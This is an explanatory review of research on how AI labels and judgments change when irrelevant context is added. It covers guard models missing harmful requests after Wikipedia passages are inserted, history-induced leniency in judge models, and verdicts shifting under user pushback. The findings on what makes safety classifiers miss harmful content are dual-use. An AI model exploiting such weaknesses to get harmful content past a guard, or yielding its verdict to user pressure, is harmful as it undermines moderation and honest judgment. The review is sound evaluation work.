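GPT-4.1 nano certainly changed more labels than any other model, because its lowest possible rate is above the highest possible rate of any other model. The other five ranges all overlap, so GPT-5 mini could be the most or least stable of those five.

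The share of correct labels lost has no such uncertainty, since a correct label can only change by becoming wrong. Four models lost nearly the same share, between 5.9% and 6.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 nano lost more than twice that, and the difference between these two is small enough to be chance. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models started with different sets of correct labels. GPT-4.1 nano overused "no risk", so harmless messages probably make up an unusually large part of its 811 correct labels.

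Of the 659 labels that GPT-4.1 nano changed, 535 (81%) were corrections. It had far more errors to correct than the other models, which raised its flip rate. If it had started with as many correct labels as GPT-5 mini, but had still corrected wrong labels and lost correct ones at its own rates, about 25% of its labels would have changed instead of 39%. By this rough calculation, its low starting accuracy accounts for about half of the gap between the two models' flip rates.

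GPT-5 mini's stability came partly from repeating its errors. Its published consistency of 88% includes the 248 messages, 15% of the test set, that it labeled incorrectly both with and without the therapists' material. When it had the material, it corrected under a third of its errors, the lowest share of the six models.

The two Gemini models allow the closest to a fair comparison of sizes, because they come from the same company and generation and started with nearly the same number of correct labels. Pro, which Google sells as the more capable model, lost 189 of those labels, while Flash lost only 88. The researchers were surprised that Pro changed so much without becoming more accurate. They explain that it began to catch panic attacks it had missed but also to flag messages it had previously recognised as harmless, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. This explains why accuracy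 stayed flat, but not why Pro, presumably the larger model, changed more.

People outside Google can only presume how large its models are. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, gave Google and OpenAI no points for basic model information, a category that includes size. CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* notes that Anthropic does not disclose the size of its Claude 4 models, which include Sonnet 4. All six models in Wysa's test come from these three companies, so the researchers had no published sizes to rank them by.

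Product names give only hints, and they don't fit the claim well. The researchers call GPT-5 mini the most advanced model in their test. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), it is the middle of three sizes and costs a fifth as much as the full GPT-5. The model with the lowest published change rate may well be one of the smaller ones.

GPT-4.1 nano differs from the others in more than size. It answers without a reasoning step, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 nano*, whereas GPT-5 mini and o4-mini are reasoning models. It is also much weaker in general. OpenAI reports that it scored 50.3% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 82.3% for GPT-5 mini and 81.4% for o4-mini. Its many label changes could come from its size, its lack of reasoning or a poor grasp of the categories, and a comparison of six commercial products can't separate these causes.

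### How many labels would have changed anyway?

The researchers ran each model once with retrieval and once without, so they did not measure how much the labels vary between identical runs. They describe the results as reproducible because they set the temperature to zero, but that setting probably had no effect on two of the models, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini. Microsoft's documentation lists temperature as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models, including o4-mini. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that only the default temperature of 1 is allowed, and gives GPT-5 mini as an example. GPT-5 mini's labels may vary more between runs at that temperature.

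Labels also vary when the temperature setting does work. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents, had a model label 200 packages twice at temperature zero. The label changed for 11 packages (5.5%), and for 18 when the researchers reworded the prompt. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, 3% to 7% of a judge model's labels changed between identical runs. The models and tasks differ from Wysa's, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that noise could account for a large part of GPT-5 mini's 12% but only a small part of GPT-4.1 nano's 39%.

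Chance alone would make about as many labels newly correct as newly incorrect. With retrieval, GPT-4.1 nano gained 411 more correct labels than it lost, which chance can't plausibly explain. GPT-5 mini gained only 27 more than it lost, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time. A second run of GPT-5 mini without retrieval would show how many of its 201 label changes required retrieval.

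## Which harmless additions change a safety verdict?

Text with no bearing on the right label tests stability more strictly than the messages that Wysa's software retrieved, which often gave a model good reason to change its label. Researchers have tried adding encyclopaedia passages, earlier answers in the same conversation, unrelated sentences and a retelling of the same story, and each changed some labels. In several experiments, though, the instructions or the names of the labels also changed, so the added text may not have caused the whole effect.

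### Encyclopaedia passages around a request

She et al. added Wikipedia passages to harmful requests and tested five guard models. Three were Llama Guard 2 and 3, with 8 billion parameters each, and Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion. The other two were GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, general models from OpenAI with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, which the researchers used as guard models by giving them Llama Guard's prompt. All five ran at temperature zero.

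With five passages added, the models changed between 3% and 24% of their labels for requests, or 10.9% on average. On average, 72% of these changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", and the share of harmful requests they missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing 24% of its labels, about nine in ten of them from "unsafe" to "safe". Out of every 100 harmful requests, it therefore missed about 22 that it had caught without the passages and caught about 2 that it had missed.

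For chatbots' replies, the flip rates ranged from 5% to 15% and averaged 8.4%, but the models ranked differently than they did on requests. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable model on requests and the least stable on replies, where it changed 15% of its labels. Among the three Llama Guards, Llama Guard 3 went from most stable on requests to least stable on replies, while Llama Guard 4 went from least to most stable. Only GPT-oss-120B was more stable than its smaller version on both tasks. A company that chooses a guard model for its stability on requests could easily end up with one that is unstable on replies.

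Of the 150 flips on replies that the researchers judged by hand, 64% were negative. The share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4, but these figures are rough because each model had only 30 flips. The researchers conclude that the passages often make guard models miss harmful replies that they had flagged. But they also judged 50 flips on replies to harmless requests, and 46.5% of all 200 flips went from "safe" to "unsafe", so the passages made models start flagging replies almost as often as they made them stop.

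She et al. don't report how often labels differed between identical runs. In other studies, repeating a run at temperature zero changed about 1% to 7% of labels. Noise on that scale could explain most of the steadiest model's flips, but not Llama Guard 4's 24% flip rate. It also can't explain why most flips on requests were negative, because noise alone would produce about as many positive flips as negative ones.

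### How many passages, and does the topic matter?

A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips. When the researchers varied the number of passages from one to ten, the flip rate barely rose for most models. On replies, GPT-oss-20B's flip rate rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight, and the other models' rates rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The researchers conclude that context length is probably not the main cause.

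Adding more passages changed the share of flips that were negative more than it changed the total number of flips. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's flips on requests were negative, so the gains nearly cancelled out the losses. With ten passages, 95% were negative. For Llama Guard 3, the share rose from 50% to 75%. The flip rate alone therefore understates the further harm that extra passages do for these two models.

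The researchers placed the passages and the request in a standard template. It opens with an instruction to answer the question using only one's own knowledge and the documents that follow, then lists the documents, and then gives the request. They compared the bare request with the complete template but did not test the template without documents. One would expect a jump at the first passage and a near plateau afterwards if the template itself caused many of the flips. Running the guard models on an empty template would test this with little compute.

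The researchers tested whether the topic matters by replacing the best-matching passages with five drawn at random from a collection of almost 28 million. On replies, this lowered the flip rates of four models by 1.4 to 2.6 points. On requests, it lowered them for Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models but raised them for Llama Guard 4 and, slightly, for Llama Guard 2. Passages on the same topic are somewhat more disruptive for most models, perhaps because they distract from the request. But many flips remained with random passages, which are very unlikely to be relevant to the request.

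The results also held when the researchers found passages with Contriever, which matches meaning, instead of BM25, the word-matching method used in the main experiment. Flip rates on requests fell for all five models but remained substantial.

The template put the passages inside the user's last message, which Llama Guard's prompt tells a model to assess. Although the passages were irrelevant to what the user wanted, a guard model that took them into account was arguably following its instructions.

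### The pull towards "safe"

In the same experiment on harmless requests, She and colleagues used 1,569 questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, drawn from two collections. The passages changed about 14% of the labels on average, slightly more than for harmful requests, but only 33% of these flips were negative. Most turned a false alarm into a correct "safe", so the passages shifted labels mainly toward "safe" here.

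Adding harmless text therefore tends to push the label towards "safe", which makes labels less accurate for harmful requests and more accurate for harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable model on harmful requests but changed the fewest labels on harmless ones. The GPT-oss models missed the fewest harmful requests but raised the most false alarms on harmless ones.

Some labels moved against this push. By a rough estimate from the combined averages, about 8 of every 100 harmful requests went from "unsafe" to "safe" and 3 went from "safe" to "unsafe". Of every 100 harmless requests, about 9 went to "safe" and 5 to "unsafe". An operator could offset the general push by making the guard model stricter whenever a request arrives with retrieved text, but a stricter threshold can't restore labels that moved in different directions for different requests.

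The researchers offer two explanations for the shift toward "safe". Guard models may associate informative, encyclopaedic text with safe content, or they may default to "safe" when the input becomes more complicated. Their experiments don't show which is right. Testing with passages of gossip or fiction might, since these would complicate the input without resembling an encyclopaedia.

The benefit for harmless requests doesn't seem to extend to the replies to them. The researchers judged 50 flips on these replies, and 62% were negative.

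### Two attempted fixes

She and her colleagues also tried two general remedies. The first was to let the GPT-oss models reason longer before giving a label. For GPT-oss-120B, this lowered the flip rate by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on replies. It also lowered the share of negative flips on requests, though most flips were still negative. GPT-oss-20B often ran out of tokens while reasoning and gave no label in about 20% of cases. A guard model has to check every message quickly, so the researchers consider the extra computing impractical for such a small gain.

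The second remedy was a revised prompt, which warned the models that the message might contain retrieved passages and told them to ignore these. Flip rates fell for all five models on replies but for only three on requests. On requests, the negative share of flips rose for four models, which the researchers count against the new prompt. But negative flips can become less frequent even when their share rises. If a model's flip rate fell from 10% to 8% while the negative share rose from 70% to 80%, negative flips would fall from 7.0% to 6.4% of requests. The change in the number of missed requests would better show whether the new prompt helped.

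### Earlier answers in the same conversation

Operators can save money by sending many items through one conversation instead of starting a new one for each. The model then sees each item along with the earlier items and its own answers to them. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments", tests whether this history affects the model's judgments.

Twelve models answered yes/no questions about pieces of code ("Is this code production-ready?"), forum comments ("Is this comment appropriate?") and meals ("Is this a healthy choice?"). They judged each item alone and then after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The answers in each history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit wrote the histories and presented the answers to each model as its own. Each condition had ten runs at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of 84,088 responses.

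Adding a history changed the model's most common answer over ten runs in 15.3% of comparisons. The figure was 29.3% for code, 10.9% for comments and 6.4% for meals. Longer histories had no more effect overall than short ones, so the full effect is already present after five turns. Items where a model's answers had varied between runs shifted about three times as far as items where it always gave the same answer.

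Temkit describes the average effect as a shift of about five percentage points in the probability of "no", and much of the paper describes it as a shift towards "no". This conflicts with the paper's formula, which subtracts the probability of a target answer without the history from its probability with the history. The target is "yes" after a mostly "yes" history and "no" after the other two kinds.

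| Earlier answers | Reported score | What it means by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | "no" became 11.3 points less likely |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | "yes" became 5.3 points more likely |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | "no" became 10.1 points less likely |

By the formula, all three kinds of history moved the answers towards "yes". The same happened in a separate test on code. Without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a probability of 13% and Llama 3.2 3B gave it 14%. Every history raised both probabilities, even a mostly "no" one. In one of the paper's most extreme moderation examples, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" in all ten runs without a history, and accepted it in all ten after a mostly "no" one.

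The most likely reading is therefore that a history of earlier judgements makes a model more lenient, since "yes" means that the code, comment or meal is fine. The average shift would also be closer to nine points than five. The headline figure is smaller because a move towards "yes" counts as negative after two kinds of history and positive after the third, so the scores partly cancel out.

Temkit interprets the pattern differently, arguing that models follow the history when it agrees with an item's correct answer (+0.055) and resist it when it disagrees (−0.116). These figures are almost the same as those for mostly "yes" and mostly "no" histories. Since Temkit coded two thirds of the items as "yes", a general drift towards "yes" would produce the same pattern. The study's code repository, chutapp's *AMEL*, which describes an earlier version of the results, says that models move towards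 whichever answer was common in the history. The newer figures don't support that either, because mostly "yes" histories raised "yes" the least.

One of Temkit's control experiments suggests that the earlier judgements were relevant. Two models judged the code after 50 general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, instead of 50 evenly split judgements. By the formula, the trivia made "no" about 5 points less likely for GPT-4.1 Nano, which could be chance, and 18 points less likely for Llama 3.2 3B. The earlier judgements had made it 30 and 45 points less likely. Irrelevant text can therefore shift a small model's answers, but most of the shift depended on the history containing judgements.

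That makes sense, because the answers in Temkit's histories were all correct. Fifty correct judgements show a model what standard to apply to a vague question, such as whether code is ready for production, much as labelled examples would. Without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected almost all of the code, though Temkit had labelled most of it acceptable. Some of what the paper calls bias may have been an improvement. The paper's scores measure only the size of the shift, not how many answers became correct.

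The result for moderation is the least certain of the three. Temkit, the paper's only author, wrote all the test items, just 21 per subject. When Temkit's analysis allowed for the choice of items, the range of plausible effects for comments included zero. Five outside annotators also agreed only moderately on which comments were clearly acceptable, clearly unacceptable or borderline. Of all responses, 7% contained no clear "yes" or "no", and in the worst case these could account for nearly all of the average effect.

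The models differed considerably.

| Model | Average score, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −12.0 | −14.5 to −9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −3.8 | −5.5 to −2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −7.7 | −10.2 to −5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6.0 | −8.4 to −3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −4.1 | −5.8 to −2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −7.1 | −10.3 to −3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −9.4 | −12.8 to −6.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −7.4 | −10.0 to −4.7 |
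| Llama 3.2 3B | −12.9 | −15.7 to −10.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | +2.5 | +1.6 to +3.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −1.6 | −3.0 to −0.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | +3.2 | +0.8 to +5.6 |

Temkit concludes that bigger models usually shift less, but regards only the gap between GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5.2 as convincing evidence. The three Claude models differ little, and the bigger of the two Gemini models shifted more, though there is much less data for Gemini. The scores are a poor guide to stability. A model that became 10 points more likely to answer "yes" after every kind of history would score only −3.3, because the positive score for one kind would cancel one of the negative scores. The Qwen models' near-zero scores therefore don't prove that their answers stayed the same.

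*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports a similar shift towards leniency when a judge model checks several criteria in one call instead of one at a time. A judge with three billion parameters became more likely to mark criteria as met, whether or not they were, while a judge with 20 billion parameters changed less. Checking the criteria together also lowered agreement between repeated calls in seven of eight settings.

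In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026) included a previous score among the background details in the judge's input, and seven of eight judge models moved their ratings towards it. A previous score is relevant if it comes from a competent judge, but it is still unwelcome when the new rating is meant to be independent.

### Harmful sentences among harmless ones

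A moderation system may also receive a whole thread and have to find the few harmful sentences in it. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) simulated this with numbered lists of sentences drawn at random from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) had to return the numbers of the harmful sentences.

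The researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. As the lists grew, all three models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences, and a smaller share of the sentences they flagged was harmful. The researchers show the size of these declines only in graphs.

Only the first decline is evidence that the added sentences affected the models, because the second would happen even if those sentences had no effect. Suppose a model flags 90% of harmful sentences and 10% of harmless ones, however long the list is. In a list with 10 of each, it flags 9 harmful sentences and 1 harmless one, so 90% of its flags are correct. In a list with the same 10 harmful sentences and 190 harmless ones, it flags 9 harmful and 19 harmless sentences, so only 32% of its flags are correct.

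The models also flagged sentences less readily in a list. When Llama 3 judged sentences from the hate speech collection one at a time, it found 89% of the hateful ones, but it flagged 71% of all sentences when only 38% were hateful. In lists, the share it flagged was much closer to the true share. When harmful sentences were rare, its overall accuracy across both classes was slightly better in lists than one at a time for two of the three collections. Surrounding text can therefore correct a model that flags too many sentences, but the model also misses more harmful ones.

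The added sentences were irrelevant, since the researchers picked them at random. But the comparison with single sentences also changes the task. A model judging one sentence answers "yes" or "no", whereas a model given a list has to find the harmful sentences and copy out their numbers. Ghorbanpour and Fraser observe that the models estimated the amount of harmful content fairly well but often picked the wrong sentences. Some of the misses may therefore be mistakes in tracking or copying the numbers rather than in judging the sentences. Comparing short lists with long ones keeps the task the same, but such mistakes are still easier to make in a longer list.

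The models also generally found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third of the list and least reliably in the last third. In a real thread, they would be most likely to miss harm in the newest comments, which are usually the ones that still need a decision.

### The same story told differently

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) compares how a trivial addition and a larger rewrite affect moral judgements, rather than safety labels. The study used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or whether there was too little information to decide. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then edited the posts, and the four models judged them again.

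Adding one irrelevant sentence, for instance about unusually warm weather that day, flipped 8.1% of the verdicts. The researchers group this edit with two other trivial ones, which together flipped 7.5%. They attribute most of these flips to noise, since 8.3% of verdicts also varied when the models judged the original post three times.

That noise floor is too high for this comparison because it counts every post on which any of three runs differed. Comparing two runs at a time lowers it to about 5.5%. Comparing a new run with the most common verdict of the three, as the researchers did for the edited posts, should lower it further. For GPT-4.1, the trivial edits flipped 7.3% of verdicts, nearly twice its noise floor of 3.9% even before any correction. The irrelevant sentence probably did change some verdicts, though not many. Unintended edits by Gemini may account for some of these changes,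 since one of two reviewers found such edits in 19 of 100 edited posts.

Retelling the story from a different point of view had a much larger effect. It flipped 24.3% of verdicts, ranging from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers conclude that models treat the narrator's perspective as morally significant even when the events are the same.

But perspective probably explains only a small part of the 24.3%, which is an average of two rewrites. One retold the story in the third person and flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the original posts' first person and still flipped 21.3%. It removed the references to Reddit and replaced the forum's usual question, whether the narrator is "the asshole", with "Am I at fault?" The instructions and label names changed to match. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* found that changing label names alone can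 change which labels a model assigns. The third-person version also changed the label names, and it flipped only six percentage points more verdicts than the first-person one.

These changes can also be relevant to the verdict. Someone can be at fault without deserving the forum's ruder term, so a different answer to the new question may be correct. The researchers acknowledge that a retelling can subtly change who seems responsible or what someone intended.

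A third group of edits added a sentence about how the narrator or others saw the conflict, and these flipped 10.8% of verdicts. In one post, the narrator had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but three blamed the narrator after an edit replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". The events were the same, but a person giving advice might also consider the narrator's attitude, so the new sentence is hard to call irrelevant, unlike a detail about the weather.

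### How the effects compare

The studies used different tasks and measures, so their figures don't form a ranking. The last column lists what else could explain each effect.

| Study | Addition | Models | Size of effect | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She and colleagues, requests | Five Wikipedia passages | Five guard models | 3–24% of labels flipped, mean 10.9% | A template with new instructions |
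| She and colleagues, replies | Five Wikipedia passages | Five guard models | 5–15% flipped, mean 8.4% | A template with new instructions |
| Temkit | 5 to 50 earlier judgements | Twelve general models | 15.3% of most common answers changed, 10.9% for comments | Correct examples in the history |
| Temkit | 50 trivia questions | Two small models | "No" 5 and 18 points less likely for code | Chance, for the smaller effect |
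| Ghorbanpour and Fraser | Unrelated harmless sentences | Three small models | Smaller share of harmful sentences found | Errors in copying sentence numbers |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | One irrelevant sentence | Four general models | 8.1% of verdicts flipped | Noise and stray edits |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Retelling in the first or third person | Four general models | 21.3% and 27.3% flipped | New question and label names |

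## Why do single labels change while average accuracy stays flat?

Accuracy depends on the difference between gained and lost labels, while the flip rate depends on their sum. Suppose a model chooses between two labels, and added context turns a share G of the items from wrong to right and a share L from right to wrong. Then

change in accuracy = G − L

flip rate = G + L.

In Wysa's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed at least a fifth of its labels, but its accuracy hardly moved because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

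In content moderation, the same cancelling can hide a loss of safety. At the average rates of change that Wikipedia passages caused in She and colleagues' experiments, a guard model labelling 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests would lose roughly 13 correct labels and gain 12. Accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point, although 25 of the 200 labels would change. The model would miss eight harmful requests it had previously caught and catch only three it had previously missed.

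Average accuracy stays flat when a change in context corrects about as many labels as it makes wrong, but it isn't obvious why the two numbers should be so close. A classifier that is right 80% of the time has four times as many right labels as wrong ones. For its accuracy to stay flat, a wrong label must be four times as likely to be corrected as a right label is to become wrong.

Wrong answers seem easier to change, even when the added text is blank. In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026) inserted a run of spaces after one sentence of a medical exam question, trying each sentence in turn. Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy stayed at 73.4% because 1.4% of all answers became right and 1.4% became wrong. This means that 5.3% of the wrong answers became right, while only 1.9% of the right answers became wrong. The changes don't always balance,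 however. With the same blank text, 5.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers became right and 12.5% became wrong, so its accuracy fell by about seven points.

### Nonsense in front of exam questions

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested this pattern with text that carried no information about the answer. They made pseudo-words from random letters, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", and removed any that looked like common English words. They built ten 10,000-token contexts from the rest and placed one at a time in front of a question.

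Eight models answered questions from four sets. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from specialists, and SimpleQA asks for short facts. The researchers used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the other sets. They turned reasoning off, or used the lowest setting for models that always reason.

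At a temperature of 1.0, each model answered every question 20 times without context and twice with each of the ten contexts. Let s_i0 be the share of correct answers to question i without context, and s_ij the share with context j. With M contexts, the average change for the question is

Δ_i = (1/M) Σ_j s_ij − s_i0.

*Instability* is the average size of this change over all N questions, whatever its direction:

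I = (1/N) Σ_i |Δ_i|.

*Worst-tail degradation* is the average loss among the tenth of questions that lost the most. If m is a tenth of N, rounded up, then

W = −(1/m) Σ Δ_i, summed over the m questions with the lowest Δ_i.

Suppose a test has ten questions. Context lowers the share of correct answers to one question from 90% to 50%, raises it for another from 30% to 70%, and doesn't affect the other eight. Average accuracy stays the same because the two changes cancel. Instability is 8%, which is the two 40-point changes averaged over ten questions. Worst-tail degradation is 40%, because the worst tenth of the test is the one question that fell 40 points.

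Neither measure is a flip rate, because a question that goes from 95% correct to 55% adds a change of 40 points even though the most common answer is still right. The formula also averages over the ten contexts before taking the size of the change. If one context helps with a question and another hurts, the two effects cancel, so instability can understate the effect of a single context.

Both measures would be above zero even if context had no effect, so the researchers estimated a noise floor from the answers without context and subtracted it from both. These are the results for MMLU-Pro.

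| Model | Accuracy without context | Change in accuracy, in points | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4% | 21.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3% | 47.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6% | 15.3% |
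| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9% | 17.6% |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of average accuracy hiding changes on individual questions. Its accuracy was the same with and without the nonsense, but its chance of a correct answer fell by about 20 points on the worst tenth of questions. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that used no reasoning. Its accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points on any of the four sets, and its worst-tail degradation was at most 12.2%.

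The study's highest instability (13.6%, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and highest worst-tail degradation (53.2%, for Mistral Large 3) both occurred on GPQA. These are weaker examples of flat accuracy, because Gemini's accuracy rose by 8.5 points and Mistral's fell by 3.0. An ordinary accuracy test would have detected at least Gemini's change.

Choosing the worst tenth of questions after seeing the results partly selects for bad luck. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, using half of the runs to choose the questions and the other half to measure the loss. Mistral's loss on GPQA was then 61.7%, so luck doesn't explain the loss.

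A model's label can change even when the rest of its output changes only slightly. When asked for 22 / 2 + 9, GPT-5.4 began with the option for 19 whether or not nonsense words came before the question. Without them, it reached 20 in its explanation and corrected itself, but with them it wrote that 11 + 9 is 19. The nonsense words helped on another question, which asked for a vowel without a vertical axis of symmetry. GPT-5.4 correctly chose E with them, after choosing Z, which isn't a vowel, without them.

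All of these were exam and factual questions, so we can only infer that moderation labels behave the same way. A guard model usually picks one of two labels and applies a written policy. The task involves no arithmetic, but recalling a single fact wouldn't settle a borderline post either. The inference is plausible because the guard-model experiments also found flips in both directions, but nobody has yet reported these two measures for safety labels.

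### Each model has its own fragile questions

Answers to most questions hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, the 10% of questions where accuracy rose most and the 10% where it fell most accounted for 88% of all the change. These were not badly worded questions that trip up every model. Three judge models flagged ambiguous questions, and their flags were unrelated to how much GPT-5.4's answers changed.

The affected questions also barely overlapped between models. The correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. Two models' lists of their 50 most worsened questions shared about 8 on average, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Random variation between runs can't explain the low overlap, because each model's own changes were fairly repeatable. The changes in two halves of a model's runs had an average correlation of 0.73. A list of fragile questions from one model is therefore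 of little use for another.

The researchers also tried random real tokens, web pages and a history of other questions with their answers. For a given model, the different kinds of irrelevant text affected some of the same questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between GPT-5.4's changes under different kinds of text was 0.37. The question-and-answer history caused the most instability, perhaps because it looks most like the task itself.

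### Context length, reasoning and training

Ten tokens of nonsense were enough to cause some instability, and longer contexts generally caused more. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100 tokens. Length also affected which questions changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. Testing a classifier with a one-line addition therefore reveals little about which items would change label with a long document.

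A little reasoning made the models much steadier. When GPT-4.1 worked step by step before answering MMLU-Pro questions, instability fell from 4.3% to 1.3% and worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%. The gain was smaller on SimpleQA, where degradation fell from 11.8% to 7.6%, probably because reasoning helps less when the model can't recall a fact. GPT-5.4 improved sharply between no reasoning and the low setting, but raising the setting from medium to high didn't reduce its worst-tail degradation further. She et al. also found only a small benefit from longer reasoning in GPT-oss models, which always reason at least a little.

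Training can make a model both more accurate and less stable. In the open model Olmo 3 7B, instability grew during the first stage of training, when the model learned from general text. Fine-tuning on example conversations then raised instability substantially but barely changed accuracy. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, raised both. The finished Gemma 4 12B chat model was more accurate than the version before this later training (78.5% against 58.5%), but its worst-tail degradation was also higher (40.7% against 24.5%). Part of that increase may only reflect that a more accurate model has more correct answers to lose.

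### How far a label is from changing

An item's *margin* is how far the model's probability for its label is from the point where the label would change. It is easiest to measure in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 0.5. For a classifier with two labels, the log-odds are the difference between the labels' raw scores.

Suppose a paragraph lowers the log-odds of "unsafe" by 0.5 for every post. A post with a probability of 0.55 drops to 0.43, and its label changes to "safe". A post at 0.95 drops only to 0.92 and keeps its label.

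This would also explain the flat accuracy, as long as the model's probabilities are realistic. Of 100 posts that such a model calls "unsafe" with probability 0.55, about 55 are unsafe and 45 are not. If the paragraph changes all 100 labels to "safe", the model loses about 55 correct labels and gains about 45. In a set of 1,000 posts where the other labels stay the same, 10% of the labels flip but accuracy falls by only about one point. The gains and losses nearly cancel because such a model is wrong almost half the time on the items it is least sure about.

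Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, measured such shifts in models that answer yes/no questions about pictures. They added an unrelated Wikipedia passage to each question and compared the log-odds of "yes" before (m₀) and after (m). For the model LLaVA-1.5 on a test called MME, the best-fitting line was

m = 0.54 m₀ − 1.08.

The passage roughly halved the model's confidence and then pushed it towards "no". On this line, a "yes" stays "yes" only if the original margin, m₀, was above 2.0, a probability above about 88%. The passage changed 9.0% of the model's answers, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. Across the models and tests, answers changed most often where the original margin was small.

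Changes to the item itself give similar results. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), Yu, Xie and colleagues left out accents and apostrophes or added typing errors in French questions. At the heavier of two levels, the accuracy of six models fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 points, and the answers that went from right to wrong clustered in the quarter of questions with the smallest margins.

A label can change even when its margin is large. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and varied only how a computer ran them. Rounding differences changed labels only when the top two were nearly tied. But computers often pad short texts with blanks so that they can process several together. In classifiers built on the older GPT-2 design, extra padding gave every real word a new position number, which changed the model's input. Labels then changed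 in about one comparison in five, across a wide range of confidence. No labels changed in a version of Qwen3, which represents positions differently.

### How well does the margin predict changes?

Zhang and colleagues checked whether a model's uncertainty about a question predicts whether context affects its answer. They measured uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the share of correct answers without context. This value is highest when the model is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong.

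When the researchers used the same runs to measure uncertainty and the size of the change, the two had a rank correlation of 0.66 on the log-odds scale. This figure was misleading because an unlucky set of runs without context would distort both measurements together. With separate runs, the correlation fell to 0.21. Noise in the estimates limited the correlation they could observe to about 0.43, so the true link is stronger than 0.21 suggests, but uncertainty still leaves much of the change unexplained.

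The researchers also simulated a context that shifts every question's log-odds by the same amount, and the correlation was close to zero. Context therefore seems to shift the log-odds of uncertain questions more than those of other questions. Uncertain questions also start closer to the point where the label changes, as in the example with the two posts.

Uncertainty didn't predict whether the model would do better or worse on a question. That is less surprising, because the measure is the same for a question the model gets right 30% of the time and one it gets right 70% of the time.

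Testing how models respond to user pushback is closer to testing labelling. Huang and Zhang had eleven models judge whether the narrators of 240 short accounts had acted wrongly or acceptably. Each model judged each account 21 times to show how settled its verdict was. The researchers then replayed the conversation with the model's own verdict in it, with and without a new line from the user such as "I'm certain this was wrong", and compared the results. They ran about 760,000 replays across this task and a second one in arithmetic.

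The user's opinion had more effect when the margin was narrower. When the user was "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict, the effect was about 40 points larger on accounts where at least 4 of the 21 verdicts had gone the other way than on those where all 21 agreed. But all 21 agreed on most accounts, and these still contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that the opinion affected most.

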